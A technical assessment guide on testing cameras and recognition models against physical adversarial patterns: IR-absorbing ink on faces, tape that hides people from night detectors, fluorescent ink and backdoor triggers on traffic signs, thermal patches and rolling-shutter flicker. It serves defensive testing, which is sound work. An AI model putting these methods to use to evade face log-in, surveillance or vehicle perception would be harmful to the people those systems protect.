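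The assessor should test at distances from the point where the reader first recognises the object to the closest point at which it can still use the answer. A 5-metre change in distance can take the reader from no errors to errors in every frame, so the assessor should report results for each distance separately instead of an average. At each distance, the assessor should also move the camera sideways across the positions it could have in use. For a fixed reader, such as one above a conveyor belt, the assessor can move the object instead.

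The test patterns should include an evenly lit object, a plain spot or disc, a divided shape, and patterns optimised against the reader's own model. Without optimised patterns, the test measures only accidental or careless interference. If the reader resists patterns optimised for a different model, that is weak evidence of safety. In a simulation at 10 lux by Zimmer and colleagues, patterns worked in more than 95 per cent of cases on the classifier they were made for, but in only about 56 to 77 per cent on another classifier.

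The assessor should run moving tests at the reader's normal working speed, if the site allows it safely, and repeat each run several times. The frames in one run share the same sign, pattern and placement, so 900 frames from a 30-second video are closer to one trial than to 900. The assessor saves each frame's image, exposure time, label and confidence, and also the reader's final decision. A system may combine several frames before it acts, so the results for individual frames may not show whether the final decision was correct.

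Every condition also needs controls. The table explains what a wrong answer in each would suggest.

| Control | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| No test equipment | The model fails without an attack |
| Equipment in place, source off | The equipment hides or alters part of the object |
| Infrared on, no pattern | Extra brightness or colour is enough to cause an error |
| Pattern in a random position | Careful placement is unnecessary |
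| Pattern on, same camera with an infrared-cut filter | The filter leaks, or something other than infrared is involved |

The assessor should run the controls before and after the attack runs, at the same distances and light levels. If the model starts to fail with the source off, the ambient light may have changed or the camera may have moved, and the assessor should repeat the attack runs in between.

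## Testing recognition with inks, fabrics and coatings

An infrared lamp can only add light to a scene, and someone has to keep it powered and aimed. Most inks, tapes and coatings don't need power or aiming, and they can also make parts of an object darker. The optical reader often supplies the light, because night cameras and face readers have their own infrared lamps.

### How a plain-looking surface can carry a pattern

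Suppose someone puts a thin, clear layer of ink on a surface. As with a number-plate cover, light crosses the ink twice, so the surface now reflects

$$S_{\text{ink}}(\lambda) = S(\lambda)\,\tau(\lambda)^2$$

where $S$ is the reflectance of the bare surface and $\tau$ is the fraction of light that the ink transmits each time. If the ink transmits 98 per cent of the light at 550 nm but only 50 per cent at 850 nm, a person sees an area about 4 per cent darker than its surroundings, which is hard to notice if its edges are soft. A camera working at 850 nm records the same area as 75 per cent darker.

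The strength of the pattern also depends on the light source. The table shows this effect for this ink and a camera without an infrared-cut filter, treating all visible light as 550 nm and all near-infrared as 850 nm. The shares in the middle column are invented.

| Light source | Near-infrared share of the camera's signal | How much darker the inked area appears |
|---|---|---|
| White LED | 0% | 4% |
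| Daylight | 25% | 22% |
| Tungsten lamp | 60% | 47% |
| 850 nm lamp | 100% | 75% |

A coating could therefore pass a test in an LED-lit office and still mislead the same camera under a tungsten floodlight.

Retroreflective tape, like a number plate's background, looks different from different directions. A camera with lamps around its lens records the tape as bright, while a person standing a few metres to one side sees only its ordinary colour.

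### Infrared-absorbing ink on faces

In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie and colleagues applied transparent infrared-absorbing ink to volunteers' faces in four patches, on areas such as the forehead and cheeks and away from the eyes and mouth. They chose the patches' shapes and positions with a computer search, guided by the identities and confidence scores that the recognition model returned. A product that reveals only "accepted" or "rejected" would give an attacker less information to guide this search.

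The researchers tested four neural networks that match a near-infrared picture of a face to visible-light photographs of known people. All four identified every face correctly when there was no attack. For the physical test, they recorded a 35-second video, about 350 frames, in which the wearer faced the camera, looked up and turned by up to 30 degrees. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. The printed glasses come from the earlier work on near-infrared face recognition.

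| Model | Optimised ink | Ink in random places | Printed glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95% | 91% | 100% |
| LightCNN | 83% | 29% | 55% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80% | 14% | 23% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 71% | 50% | 79% |

The optimised ink had an average success rate of 82.46 per cent and the glasses 64.18 per cent, but results varied widely between models. Optimised ink fooled ResNeSt 95 per cent of the time, but random ink did so almost as often, so this result is weak evidence that the careful design mattered. The result for LightCNN-DVG is much better evidence, because optimised ink succeeded nearly six times as often as random ink. The glasses beat the optimised ink on two of the four models, but they are conspicuous to people.

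The researchers do not say how many volunteers took part, so the frames could all show one face. The results therefore give little idea of how well the ink would work across a population, however many frames there are.

The search worked well only when it modelled how skin and ink reflect the camera's lamp at different angles. When it treated each inked patch as completely black, the average success rate fell to about 45 per cent, no better than random ink. A tester who pastes black shapes into images to find the worst pattern could therefore underestimate the risk.

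All the tests used cameras with 850 nm filters. Xie and colleagues expect that a camera working at another wavelength, such as 810 nm, might record the ink differently. They base their claim that people cannot notice the ink on visible-light photographs and did not test it with observers.

### What the ink results mean for face log-in

Xie and colleagues mention Apple's and Microsoft's log-in systems as examples of near-infrared face recognition in security, but they tested research models, not these products. Their models return the closest match from a set of known people, whereas a log-in system usually compares one face with one enrolled user and accepts it if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

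This difference matters because ink that hides a person's identity would only lock that person out. To get into someone else's account, an attacker has to resemble the owner closely enough to pass the threshold. In the digital tests, the researchers made the model name a chosen person in about 52 per cent of cases on average, while their results for hiding the true identity average about 79 per cent. (Their text gives 65 per cent for hiding, but that is the average over both goals.)

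The only result reported for the physical impersonation test is the drop in the model's confidence in the wearer's true identity. With LightCNN, it fell from 0.99 to 0.27. This does not show that the model ranked the impersonation target first, let alone that a log-in system would have accepted the wearer as the target.

An attacker could also hold a photograph of the owner in front of the camera. An ordinary colour print made with dyes would probably look pale and featureless in the near-infrared, since most dyes are fairly transparent there. A print in carbon-based ink would keep its light and dark areas, so it could look much more like a face in the camera's image. Screens emit little near-infrared light, so a picture on a phone would probably appear dark.

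Face readers can also check whether a live person is present. Skin and imitation materials reflect near-infrared light differently, and Xie and colleagues cite work that uses this difference to detect prints, replayed videos, make-up and masks. An assessor should test the complete log-in system with this check switched on, using masks, screens and prints in several kinds of ink.

The enrolled volunteers have to consent, and the assessor should count wrongly accepted attempts separately from wrongly rejected ones. The number of people matters more than the number of attempts. If the system accepts no false face for any of ten randomly chosen people, it could still fail to protect up to 26 per cent of people, at 95 per cent confidence.

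### Tape on clothing at night

Niu and colleagues found that differently coloured materials reflect about equally at 850 nm, so clothing in night surveillance images is often a uniform white without visible texture. They argue that because these images rarely show strongly patterned clothes, a person detector trained on them fails easily when someone wears such clothes.

Two kinds of tape stuck on ordinary clothes formed the pattern. Black insulating tape absorbs near-infrared light and looks dark to the camera, while retroreflective tape looks bright. Retroreflective tape can be black to the eye, so both kinds can blend in with dark clothing.

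The researchers used a computer search to divide a three-dimensional model of the body into 31 parts and choose whether each should be dark or bright. The search tested the patterns on simulated people in many poses, pasted onto real night-time backgrounds. The researchers then dressed people in the tape and photographed them from all sides as they moved. The table gives results for the standard version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector.

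| Distance | People detected without tape | Detections lost, bright tape all over | Detections lost, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 m | 99% | 34% | 91% |
| 5 m | 96% | 28% | 96% |

The all-bright clothing is a useful control because it used much of the same material. It reduced detections by only about a third, so the arrangement of dark and bright areas must account for much of the rest of the attack's effect. A random mixture of both tapes would have been a stronger control, but the researchers tried this only in simulation, where it reduced detections by 13 per cent.

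The optimised pattern worked worst at 3 metres. Close to the lamp, the insulating tape no longer appeared fully black, and the untaped head, hands and feet became easier to recognise. This trend cannot be extrapolated to 20 metres, where the detector may miss people even without the pattern. The researchers do not report how many photographs they took, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty of the percentages.

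Simulation made the same detector look safer than it was. For a pattern with the head, hands and feet set to black, it predicted a loss of 47 per cent, but in the physical test the average loss in the photographs was 88 per cent.

The researchers trained a second version of the detector on 13,000 near-infrared frames showing 13 people, which made it easier to fool. In simulation, the optimised pattern removed 93 per cent of detections, and a random pattern removed 80 per cent. Thirteen people offer little variety of clothing, so a larger and more varied training set might not have the same effect. Still, a supplier's statement that a detector was "trained for infrared" is not evidence that it resists patterned clothes.

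Niu and colleagues judged how inconspicuous the tape was from photographs. Someone holding a torch near eye level, or a driver whose headlights lit the tape, would probably see the retroreflective parts shine. Workers near many surveillance cameras wear safety jackets with retroreflective strips. The strips cover much less of the body than the tape in the experiment, but they are common enough that they should be tested separately.

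### Fluorescent ink on traffic signs

Fluorescent ink absorbs light of one wavelength and emits light of a longer one. An ultraviolet photon at 365 nm carries about 3.4 electronvolts. A molecule in the ink absorbs it, loses part of the energy within a few nanoseconds, and may emit the rest as a red photon at 620 nm with 2.0 electronvolts. In colour channel $k$ of a reader, the glow adds a signal

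$$F_k \propto \phi \int E(\lambda)\,A(\lambda)\,d\lambda \;\times \int m(\lambda)\,T(\lambda)\,Q_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $E$ is the number of photons reaching the ink at each wavelength, $A$ is the fraction it absorbs, and $\phi$ is the quantum yield, the number of photons emitted for each one absorbed. The emission spectrum $m$ gives the share of emitted photons at each wavelength. $T$ and $Q_k$ describe the reader's optics and sensor, as before. Changing the lamp's wavelength alters the strength of the glow but hardly affects its colour.

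These inks emit visible light, so people can see the pattern while the lamp is on. Neither an infrared-cut filter nor an ultraviolet filter on the camera removes the pattern, because the ink has already converted the lamp's ultraviolet into visible light at the sign. The attack can escape notice only because the ink is nearly transparent when the lamp is off and the attacker decides when to switch it on.

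In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) used this effect against ordinary recognition models that nobody had tampered with. A computer search simulated glowing circles of different sizes, positions, colours and opacities, then chose those most likely to cause an error. The researchers applied ink to real signs, lit them with an ultraviolet lamp 2 metres away, and recorded them with the dashcam of a Tesla Model Y on a closed road. They ran the videos through research models on a separate computer, so the results do not describe Tesla's own driving system.

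They tried to make a blank board look like a stop sign, to make a detector miss a real sign, and to make a classifier misread one. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was right with the lamp off and wrong with it on, which is a good check that the glow caused the error. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, out of about 3,700 to 4,400 frames at each light level.

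| Ambient light | Blank board detected as stop sign (YOLOv3) | Sign missed (YOLOv3) | Sign misread (ResNet50) | Sign misread (MobileNet v2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| 500 lux | 99% | 84% | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 lux | 95% | 69% | 94% | 92% |
| 2,000 lux | 94% | 54% | 91% | 86% |
| 3,000 lux | 90% | 31% | 84% | 75% |

Hiding a sign became much harder as the surroundings grew brighter, but creating a false stop sign remained easy. A success rate for fluorescent ink would therefore mean little unless it came with the attacker's goal and the light level. The tests stopped at 3,000 lux, well below full daylight.

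In tests at about 200 lux, one classifier misread the sign in more than 91 per cent of frames at every distance up to 20 metres, while another's misreading rate fell to 70 or 77 per cent at the greatest distance. The attacks also succeeded less often at higher speeds. The false-sign attack on YOLOv3 worked in 98 per cent of frames when the car was standing still and 83 per cent at 15 km/h, the highest speed tested. The researchers tested five software defences against misreading, and none lowered the success rate by more than 2.5 percentage points.

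Yuan and colleagues describe the attack as invisible, but this is accurate only for the inactive ink and perhaps the ultraviolet beam. In the distance tests, the fluorescent area had a radius of 14 centimetres on a sign 60 centimetres square. If it was a full circle, it covered about 17 per cent of the sign, and a driver could easily have seen it glow in the dark. The driver could still read the sign correctly and dismiss the mark as graffiti. The researchers did not test what drivers noticed.

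The inactive ink also became more visible over five days on the sign. The lamp can reveal the attacker too, because some ultraviolet lamps look purple. In a simulated comparison of three inks, the green ink responded most strongly to light at 430 nm, which people see as violet.

The lamp has to be fairly close to the sign, mainly because its beam spreads out. If a small lamp spreads its light evenly, moving it from 2 to 5 metres away reduces the intensity at the sign to 16 per cent of what it was. Yuan and colleagues attribute the short range to air absorbing and scattering ultraviolet light, but that matters far less over a few metres.

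### Fluorescent ink as a hidden trigger

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a more powerful attacker, who controls the model's training and can then publish the model for others to download. During training, the attacker adds pictures of signs with a glowing red heart and labels them falsely. The finished model reads ordinary signs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the heart appears. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor.

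The researchers chose a heart because it resembles common graffiti and leaves the sign readable. They trained backdoors into two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer in words when given a picture and a question. They asked the vision-language models what the sign was and what the vehicle should do.

The physical test used 104 pictures taken at 1,000 lux, with both the camera and a 120-watt ultraviolet lamp 5 metres from the sign. The backdoor worked in 94 to 100 per cent of these pictures, depending on the model and the goal. The altered detectors were nearly as accurate as before on ordinary signs, so an acceptance test using only those signs would not have revealed the backdoor.

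At 3,000 lux, the attack's success rate in causing misreadings fell to between 84 and 90 per cent across the three models tested. The reported rate in sunny weather was 91 to 96 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because direct sunlight is far brighter than 3,000 lux. The sign may have been in shade, but without a light reading, the sunny result doesn't show that the attack works above 3,000 lux.

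The ink mainly gives the attacker control over timing. The models learned to react to pictures of a red heart, so a heart in ordinary red paint would probably trigger them too. The results table doesn't give the success rate of the same glowing heart on models without a backdoor, a control that would separate the two kinds of attack. Some of those models might have misread the sign anyway, as the models in the earlier ink study did.

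A designer needs different evidence for each of the two attacks. An optical test with many colours, shapes and positions can estimate how easily an ordinary model fails. It is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the attacker can choose almost anything as the trigger and the tester doesn't know what it is. The designer therefore also needs to know who trained the model and on what data. If a suspicious mark causes an error, it can help to run the same pictures through an independently trained model. An error in only one of them would justify a closer look at that model's training, although two models without backdoors can also disagree.

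### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects emit, typically at wavelengths of 8,000 to 14,000 nm. Silicon image sensors do not detect these wavelengths, and a coating that absorbs light at 850 nm may have no effect on a thermal image. People often call both bands "infrared", so a test report should give the wavelength.

The radiation leaving an opaque surface is approximately

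$$M = \varepsilon\,\sigma\,\Theta^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\,\Theta_s^4$$

where $\Theta$ is the surface's temperature in kelvin, $\Theta_s$ is the temperature of its surroundings and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The emissivity $\varepsilon$ is the surface's emission relative to that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature.

A pattern can therefore come from temperature or from emissivity. An insulating patch with a surface temperature of 20°C emits about 13 per cent less radiation than the surrounding clothing at 30°C. A metal foil at 30°C with an emissivity of 0.1 mostly reflects its surroundings, so in a room at 20°C the camera records it as a surface at about 21°C. A person can see the patch or the foil but not the temperature pattern that the camera records.

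Several teams have tested such patterns on real objects. Niu and colleagues describe earlier attacks on thermal person detectors that used small light bulbs, clothing made with an insulating aerogel, and warming and cooling pastes. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *InfraPatch*, summarise work in which insulating patches hid both pedestrians and vehicles from detectors. The same team later designed a single patch to work against both visible-light and infrared detectors. These attacks were mostly meant to make a detector miss an object, which is simpler than making it report a particular object that isn't there.

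Three studies from 2026 try to cause more specific errors in vision-language models adapted to infrared images: *InfraPatch*, *InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). All three are digital simulations that change pixel values in image files.

| | Hu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
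|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 300 visible-light photographs that software converted to an infrared style | 300 infrared images | Infrared images in 30 classes, 10 per class before screening |
| Change to the image | Grey patterned square, about 5% of the area | Patterned square at the edge, 2.7% of the area | Faint grid of lighter and darker cells |
| Attacker's access | Full access to the model | Full access to the attacked classifier | Model outputs only |
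| Main result | The models reported a giraffe in 86 to 100% of valid cases | One classifier's accuracy fell from 98.7 to 0.7% | The classifiers gave the chosen label in 34% of cases |

Results vary widely even within one study. Under the attack by Li and colleagues, one classifier got almost every image wrong, while another still classified 62 per cent correctly. The altered images also misled models that the researchers had not used to design them. A version of the attack designed for questions about an image lowered the share of correct answers by 11 to 17 percentage points.

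Hu et al. and Li et al. both state that they do not claim their patterns would work in the physical world. The "hot" and "cold" cells in Chen et al.'s "thermal triggers" are lighter and darker areas of a digital image.

The simulations leave out the problems of building such a pattern. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a 5 per cent patch contains about 2,500 pixels, each of which may need its own grey level. On a real surface, heat would flow between neighbouring areas and blur the pattern. A patch at the edge of the image would stay there only if the camera did not move. The studies give a good reason to check infrared vision-language models for such errors, but they provide no physical success rate for a risk assessment.

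### A test set for materials

The assessor should first measure each material with the installed reader, because a product name such as "infrared ink" does not specify a wavelength or a strength. Each sample goes on the surface it would cover in use, such as painted metal, cloth or skin, with part of the surface left bare. The assessor then subtracts the dark value from the raw pixel values of the bare and coated areas, and calculates the contrast in each colour channel with the PCS formula used for ballot inks. The bare value replaces the reflectance of the paper, and the coated value replaces that of the print. A negative result means that the coated area is brighter. A colour photograph taken under white light through an infrared-cut filter shows whether the sample also stands out in visible light. Materials with strong contrast in the reader's image but little in the photograph deserve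 the most attention.

The assessor repeats the measurement under every light source the site can have, including sunlight, street lamps, tungsten floodlights, vehicle headlights and the reader's own lamp. The tests should also include an ultraviolet lamp, since an attacker can bring one. Ultraviolet lamps can injure eyes and skin, so these tests need a safety check first.

Each material also needs a plain control of the same shape and size. If the control produces as many errors as the material, the material's special optical property is probably not the cause.

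| Material | Conditions to compare | Plain control |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared-absorbing ink or film | Each light source on its own, then the usual mixtures | Clear coating without the absorber |
| Retroreflective tape | Lamp beside the lens, and the same lamp moved to one side | Ordinary tape of the same visible colour |
| Fluorescent ink | Ultraviolet lamp on and off, in the dark and in daylight | Clear, non-fluorescent varnish under the same lamp |
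| Insulating, heated or cooled patch | Indoors, in sunshine and after dark | Similar patch at the temperature of the surrounding surface |

For fluorescent ink, a printed sticker that matches the glowing pattern is a useful second control. If the model also misreads a sign with the sticker on it, the model is vulnerable to visible marks in general, and removing fluorescent ink from signs would not solve the problem.

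Recognition tests can then use the materials with the strongest contrasts, in plain, random and optimised patterns. The assessor should also include ordinary items with similar properties, such as safety jackets, make-up, sunscreen and worn paint. These will reach the reader far more often than an attacker's ink, and any errors they cause need fixing even if nobody ever attacks the system.

Materials also change after someone applies them. Fluorescent ink can become more visible over a few days, sweat can spread ink on skin, and a cold patch warms up. The assessor should photograph each sample when it is fresh and again at the end of its expected time in use. Each photograph should be recorded with the sample's age and, for thermal tests, the surface and air temperatures. If the contrast has changed, the recognition tests should cover both states.

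## Testing with flicker and colour differences people miss

An infrared-cut filter passes visible light, including signals that people may not notice. People see a lamp as steady if it flickers fast enough, and they overlook some small colour changes that a camera records clearly. An optical reader therefore needs a flicker test even if its filter is excellent, and one that reads screens also needs a colour test.

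Guo, Wu and colleagues put the fastest flicker people can see at 50 to 90 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). But people can notice faster flicker when their eyes or the lamp move quickly, as when a car's LED tail lights seem to break up into a row of dots.

### How flicker becomes stripes

Suppose the light on an object varies as

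$$P(t) = P_0\,[\,1 + m\sin(2\pi f t)\,]$$

where $P_0$ is the average power, $f$ the flicker frequency and $m$ the flicker depth, from 0 for steady light to 1 for light that falls to zero in every cycle. Putting this into the earlier rolling-shutter integral, with row delay $d$ and exposure time $t_{\mathrm{exp}}$, gives

$$r(y) \propto P_0\,t_{\mathrm{exp}}\left[\,1 + m\,\frac{\sin(\pi f t_{\mathrm{exp}})}{\pi f t_{\mathrm{exp}}}\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f\,(t_0 + y\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}t_{\mathrm{exp}})\big)\right]$$

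The last sine repeats every $1/(fd)$ rows, which is the combined height of one bright and one dark stripe. The fraction in front of it is the share of the flicker depth that appears as stripe contrast.

For example, a camera that reads its 1,080 rows 30 microseconds apart takes 32.4 milliseconds (ms) to read a whole image. Under a lamp flickering at 1,000 Hz, each cycle lasts 1 ms and covers about 33 rows, so the image contains about 32 cycles. The contrast between bright and dark rows depends on the exposure.

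| Exposure | Flicker cycles per exposure | Share of the flicker depth left in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 ms | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 ms | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 ms | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 ms | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 2 ms | 2 | 0 |
| 4.5 ms | 4.5 | 0.07 |

*SEOYUN* (2026), a paper on exam sheets that would resist AI glasses, gives the same two formulas. It considers using flickering light to spoil the glasses' pictures, and notes that a faster flicker does not necessarily spoil them more.

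Steady ambient light reduces $m$. If the lamp supplies half the light on the object and flickers fully, $m$ is 0.5, and at an exposure of 0.25 ms the brightest rows are still about 2.6 times as bright as the darkest. Lamps that switch fully on and off leave stronger stripes between the zeros. With equal on and off times and an exposure of 1.5 ms, the contrast is 0.33 instead of 0.21. The zeros do not move, because at those exposures every row collects a whole number of cycles.

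The number of stripes on an object also depends on how many rows it covers. At 1,000 Hz, a sign 100 rows tall has three pairs of stripes across it. A sign 20 rows tall has less than one pair, so the flicker mostly makes it brighter or darker. The stripes also move from frame to frame unless the frequency is a multiple of the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, stripes from a 990 Hz lamp stay in place, because exactly 33 cycles fit between one frame and the next. At 1,000 Hz they shift by a third of a cycle each time.

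### Misreading a still object

In *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues lit objects with coloured LEDs so that the camera's red, green and blue channels each recorded different stripes. They predicted the recorded image from two photographs, one in ambient light and one with the LEDs fully on, then used a computer to search for a light signal that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choice.

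This search required knowing the camera's row delay, number of rows and exposure, but not when each exposure began. The stripes could start anywhere in the image, so the search covered many starting positions and camera angles to find a signal that worked on average.

In the main physical test, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84 per cent of 167 photographs taken from various angles at 1/2000 second. At 1/750 second, a signal designed for that exposure succeeded in 72 per cent of 194 photographs. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second. The phone recorded each photograph as 3,024 rows, about 10 microseconds apart, so an exposure of 1/2000 second spans 50 rows. At 1/250 second it spans 400 rows, which blurs away most of the detail in the light signal.

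The 84 per cent figure applies to favourably chosen labels. Stripes can form only a limited range of patterns, so Sayles and colleagues first looked for wrong labels that the classifier already tended towards. Even among those, success in simulation ranged from 99 per cent for a mug read as perfume to 35 per cent for a rifle read as binoculars.

People might notice the light, although the paper's title suggests they would not. Individual changes in the LED signal lasted a fraction of a millisecond, but the whole signal repeated only about 32 times a second, which is slow enough for people to see. An observer might notice a flicker if one half of the signal were brighter than the other or a different colour. Sayles and colleagues illustrate the human view with photographs, which cannot show whether a person would notice the light.

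Room lighting can also disrupt face recognition. In *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) rapidly switched LED lamps on and off while a camera photographed faces. One face detector missed the face in 97.67 per cent of trials, and two others missed it every time.

They also report complete success in making three face-matching models accept one person as another. This requires the attacker to control the lighting both when the legitimate user enrols and at the later check, which is a demanding condition. Both pictures then contain stripes, and these shared stripes may be much of the reason the models match the faces. The result is therefore little evidence of how the attack would perform against a system whose users enrolled under ordinary light.

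### Keeping the stripes on a moving target

In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) pointed a flickering visible laser at the camera instead of lighting the object. Stripes appeared in images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, but not in those from an eighth camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once.

The attack can produce stripes without timing information. An attacker who knows the frame rate, the number of rows and the approximate exposure can predict how thick the stripes will be, but cannot predict how high up the image they will fall without seeing the camera's video. The stripes cover much of the picture, so the attack still works when there is motion. It can hide objects but cannot produce a chosen wrong label.

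Köhler and colleagues recorded stripes with a real camera and overlaid them on driving and surveillance videos. With the laser at 750 Hz and an exposure of 0.2 ms, the detector SSD lost 82 per cent of the objects it had found in the clean frames, and Faster R-CNN lost 51 per cent. For the same total light, many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones. A bystander would probably see the laser as a steady bright spot on the camera, and so might notice the light but miss the flicker.

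*Fool the Stoplight*, a 2025 paper on traffic-light recognition, reviews another rolling-shutter attack and reports that it was more effective at making a green light read as red than a red light read as green. Mistaking green for red is usually less dangerous, although an unexpected stop can still cause a collision.

Guo and colleagues wanted a moving car to misread a sign the same way for many frames in a row, because a driving system might notice labels that change from frame to frame and hand control back to the driver. They lit the sign with coloured LEDs and used a camera from the reference hardware of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The camera reads its 1,088 rows 30 microseconds apart.

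As the car approaches, the sign covers more rows and moves to a different part of the image. With that camera's lens, a sign 75 centimetres tall covers about 94 rows at 32 metres and 300 rows at 10 metres. A roadside sensor tracked the car's distance, from which the system calculated the rows the sign would cover and stretched the light signal to fit them. This required the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution, frame rate and mounting height, and an estimate of its exposure. The attacker also needed a copy of the recognition model.

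Matching the light signal to the camera's frame rate kept the stripes still, but at an unknown height, so the attacker could not choose which wrong label would result. To choose the label, the attacker had to know when each frame began. Guo and colleagues got this timing from a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable, which requires access to the car.

They drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daytime weather. The table gives average shares of frames. The last column is for the label the attacker chose or, where the attacker could not choose one, the most frequent wrong label.

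| Light signal | Any wrong label | Chosen or most frequent wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Designed stripes, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Frame start known, car not tracked | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Frame rate matched, car tracked | 81.5% | about 50% |
| Frame start known, car tracked | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The random stripes are a valuable control because they show that this model tolerated flicker in general and failed only with designed patterns. When the frame start was known, tracking the car raised the rate for the chosen label from 35.3 to 83.2 per cent. In further runs at up to 30 km/h, speed made no clear difference. Other signs gave mixed results, and the triangular yield sign was harder to disguise than the stop sign.

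These experiments targeted one car at a time and a separate recognition model, not a complete driving system. Guo and colleagues leave testing with human observers to future work. Their light signal repeats at the frame rate of 30 Hz. In the version where the frame start is unknown, they filled the gaps between repetitions, partly to avoid visible flicker.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

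Many cameras merge a short and a long exposure of the same scene to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. The merging software relies on the light staying the same between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) pointed a lamp pulsing at 120 Hz at eight cameras. The exposures caught different amounts of the pulsed light, and the merged picture could come out darker than without the lamp.

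The result is convincing because the test compared pulsed light with steady light of the same measured strength. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80 per cent darker under pulsed light than under steady light, as were a third of those on a home security camera. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast only in places. One camera did not merge exposures, yet 27 per cent of its frames lost at least half their brightness, so merging cannot explain every case.

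In all ten trials, the pulses also made the security camera switch on its spotlight or infrared mode, as it would in the dark. This never happened under steady light or flashes at random frequencies. If a camera's night mode moves its infrared-cut filter aside, visible flicker might therefore expose the camera to near-infrared signals too.

The attack worked best at night and at close range. In a simulation, the picture's brightness fell by 15 to 80 per cent at night, depending on the lamp's power, but changed by less than 4 per cent during the day.

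### Colour pairs that people miss on a display

Flicker attacks usually change the strength of the light. A screen can instead alternate between two colours that people can barely tell apart but a camera records as clearly different. Wengrowski, Dana and colleagues (2016), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, call such pairs "differential metamers". Two different settings of an ordinary screen normally produce slightly different responses in the eye, so these pairs are not metamers in the strict sense, but the difference is too small to notice.

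The researchers found these pairs by experiment rather than calculating them from the response curves of the eye and the camera. They showed many colour pairs on a screen and sorted them by whether people saw a flicker and whether the camera could tell the colours apart. They then used 922 good and 1,558 bad pairs to train a program that predicts others.

They then hid messages in 14 pictures, each divided into 144 blocks that represented one bit each. Each picture alternated with a copy in which the blocks representing 1 had slightly different colours and the rest were unchanged. A camera about half a metre from the screen, with exposure and white balance locked, photographed both versions. Subtracting one photograph from the other revealed the message. The table gives the share of bits read wrongly, which would be about 50 per cent with guessing. A step of 5 means a colour change of 5 units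 on a scale of about 256.

| Size of step | Brightness change | Random colour change | Differential metamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.9% | 47.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 42.4% | 21.7% |
| 7 | 18.7% | 38.1% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 32.9% | 10.9% |

The trained pairs help most when the change is small. At a step of 5, if errors occur independently, an ideal error-correcting code could carry about 35 reliable bits per pair of pictures using the trained pairs, compared with about 10 using brightness changes. At a step of 10, a brightness change works slightly better, but people can easily see it.

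These results are for a communication channel, where the camera's software was set up to expect a message, had the layout of the blocks, and could subtract a clean picture. A recognition model normally has none of these, so an attack would have to cause an error through the picture alone, using colour changes chosen against that model. A step of 5 is within the 8-step limit common in digital attacks, so its size alone does not rule out an attack. But the pattern would also have to work despite blur from the screen and lens, automatic white balance, and a distance greater than half a metre.

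The researcher would then have to show that, with the same screen and camera, the model answers correctly for the original picture and wrongly for the altered one. Testing a random pattern of equally large colour changes would show whether the specific pattern mattered. Observers who do not know which picture is which would also have to be unable to tell them apart.

Fang and colleagues describe a related earlier attack in which a projector alternated two pictures on a face, one to mislead the recognition model and one to cancel the first for human viewers. It succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time against one face-matching model. People miss this attack because their eyes average the two pictures, whereas they miss the colour pairs because each change is too small to notice. The most natural place to test the colour pairs is on readers that scan tickets or payment codes from phone screens,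 because the attacker already controls the display.

### A timing test for the installed reader

The assessor can find the row delay by photographing an evenly lit white card under an LED flickering at a known frequency. If one bright and one dark stripe together cover $p$ rows, then

$$d = \frac{1}{f\,p}$$

Counting stripes across the whole image is more accurate than measuring one stripe. With 30 pairs of stripes across 1,000 rows at 1,000 Hz, $p$ is 33.3 and the delay is 30 microseconds. The image must be at the sensor's full resolution, since resizing changes the row count. Repeating the test at a second frequency is a useful check, because very fast flicker can produce misleadingly wide stripes.

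A row delay calculated from the data sheet can be wrong. The usual estimate is 1 divided by the frame rate times the number of visible rows, but some sensors also read rows that never appear in the picture. For a surveillance camera with 1,080 visible rows and 25 frames a second, this estimate gives 37 microseconds. Köhler and colleagues calculated that the camera also read 1,080 invisible rows, so the true delay was about 18.5 microseconds. The delay can also change with resolution or frame rate, so each mode in use needs its own measurement.

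Next comes the exposure range. The assessor records the exposure from the darkest to the brightest working conditions, or measures it if the reader does not report it. One way is to raise the flicker frequency slowly until the stripes first vanish, at which point one cycle fits into the exposure. If they vanish at 800 Hz, the exposure is 1.25 ms. A single short flash gives a cross-check, because it brightens about

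$$N \approx \frac{t_{\mathrm{exp}} + t_{\mathrm{on}}}{d}$$

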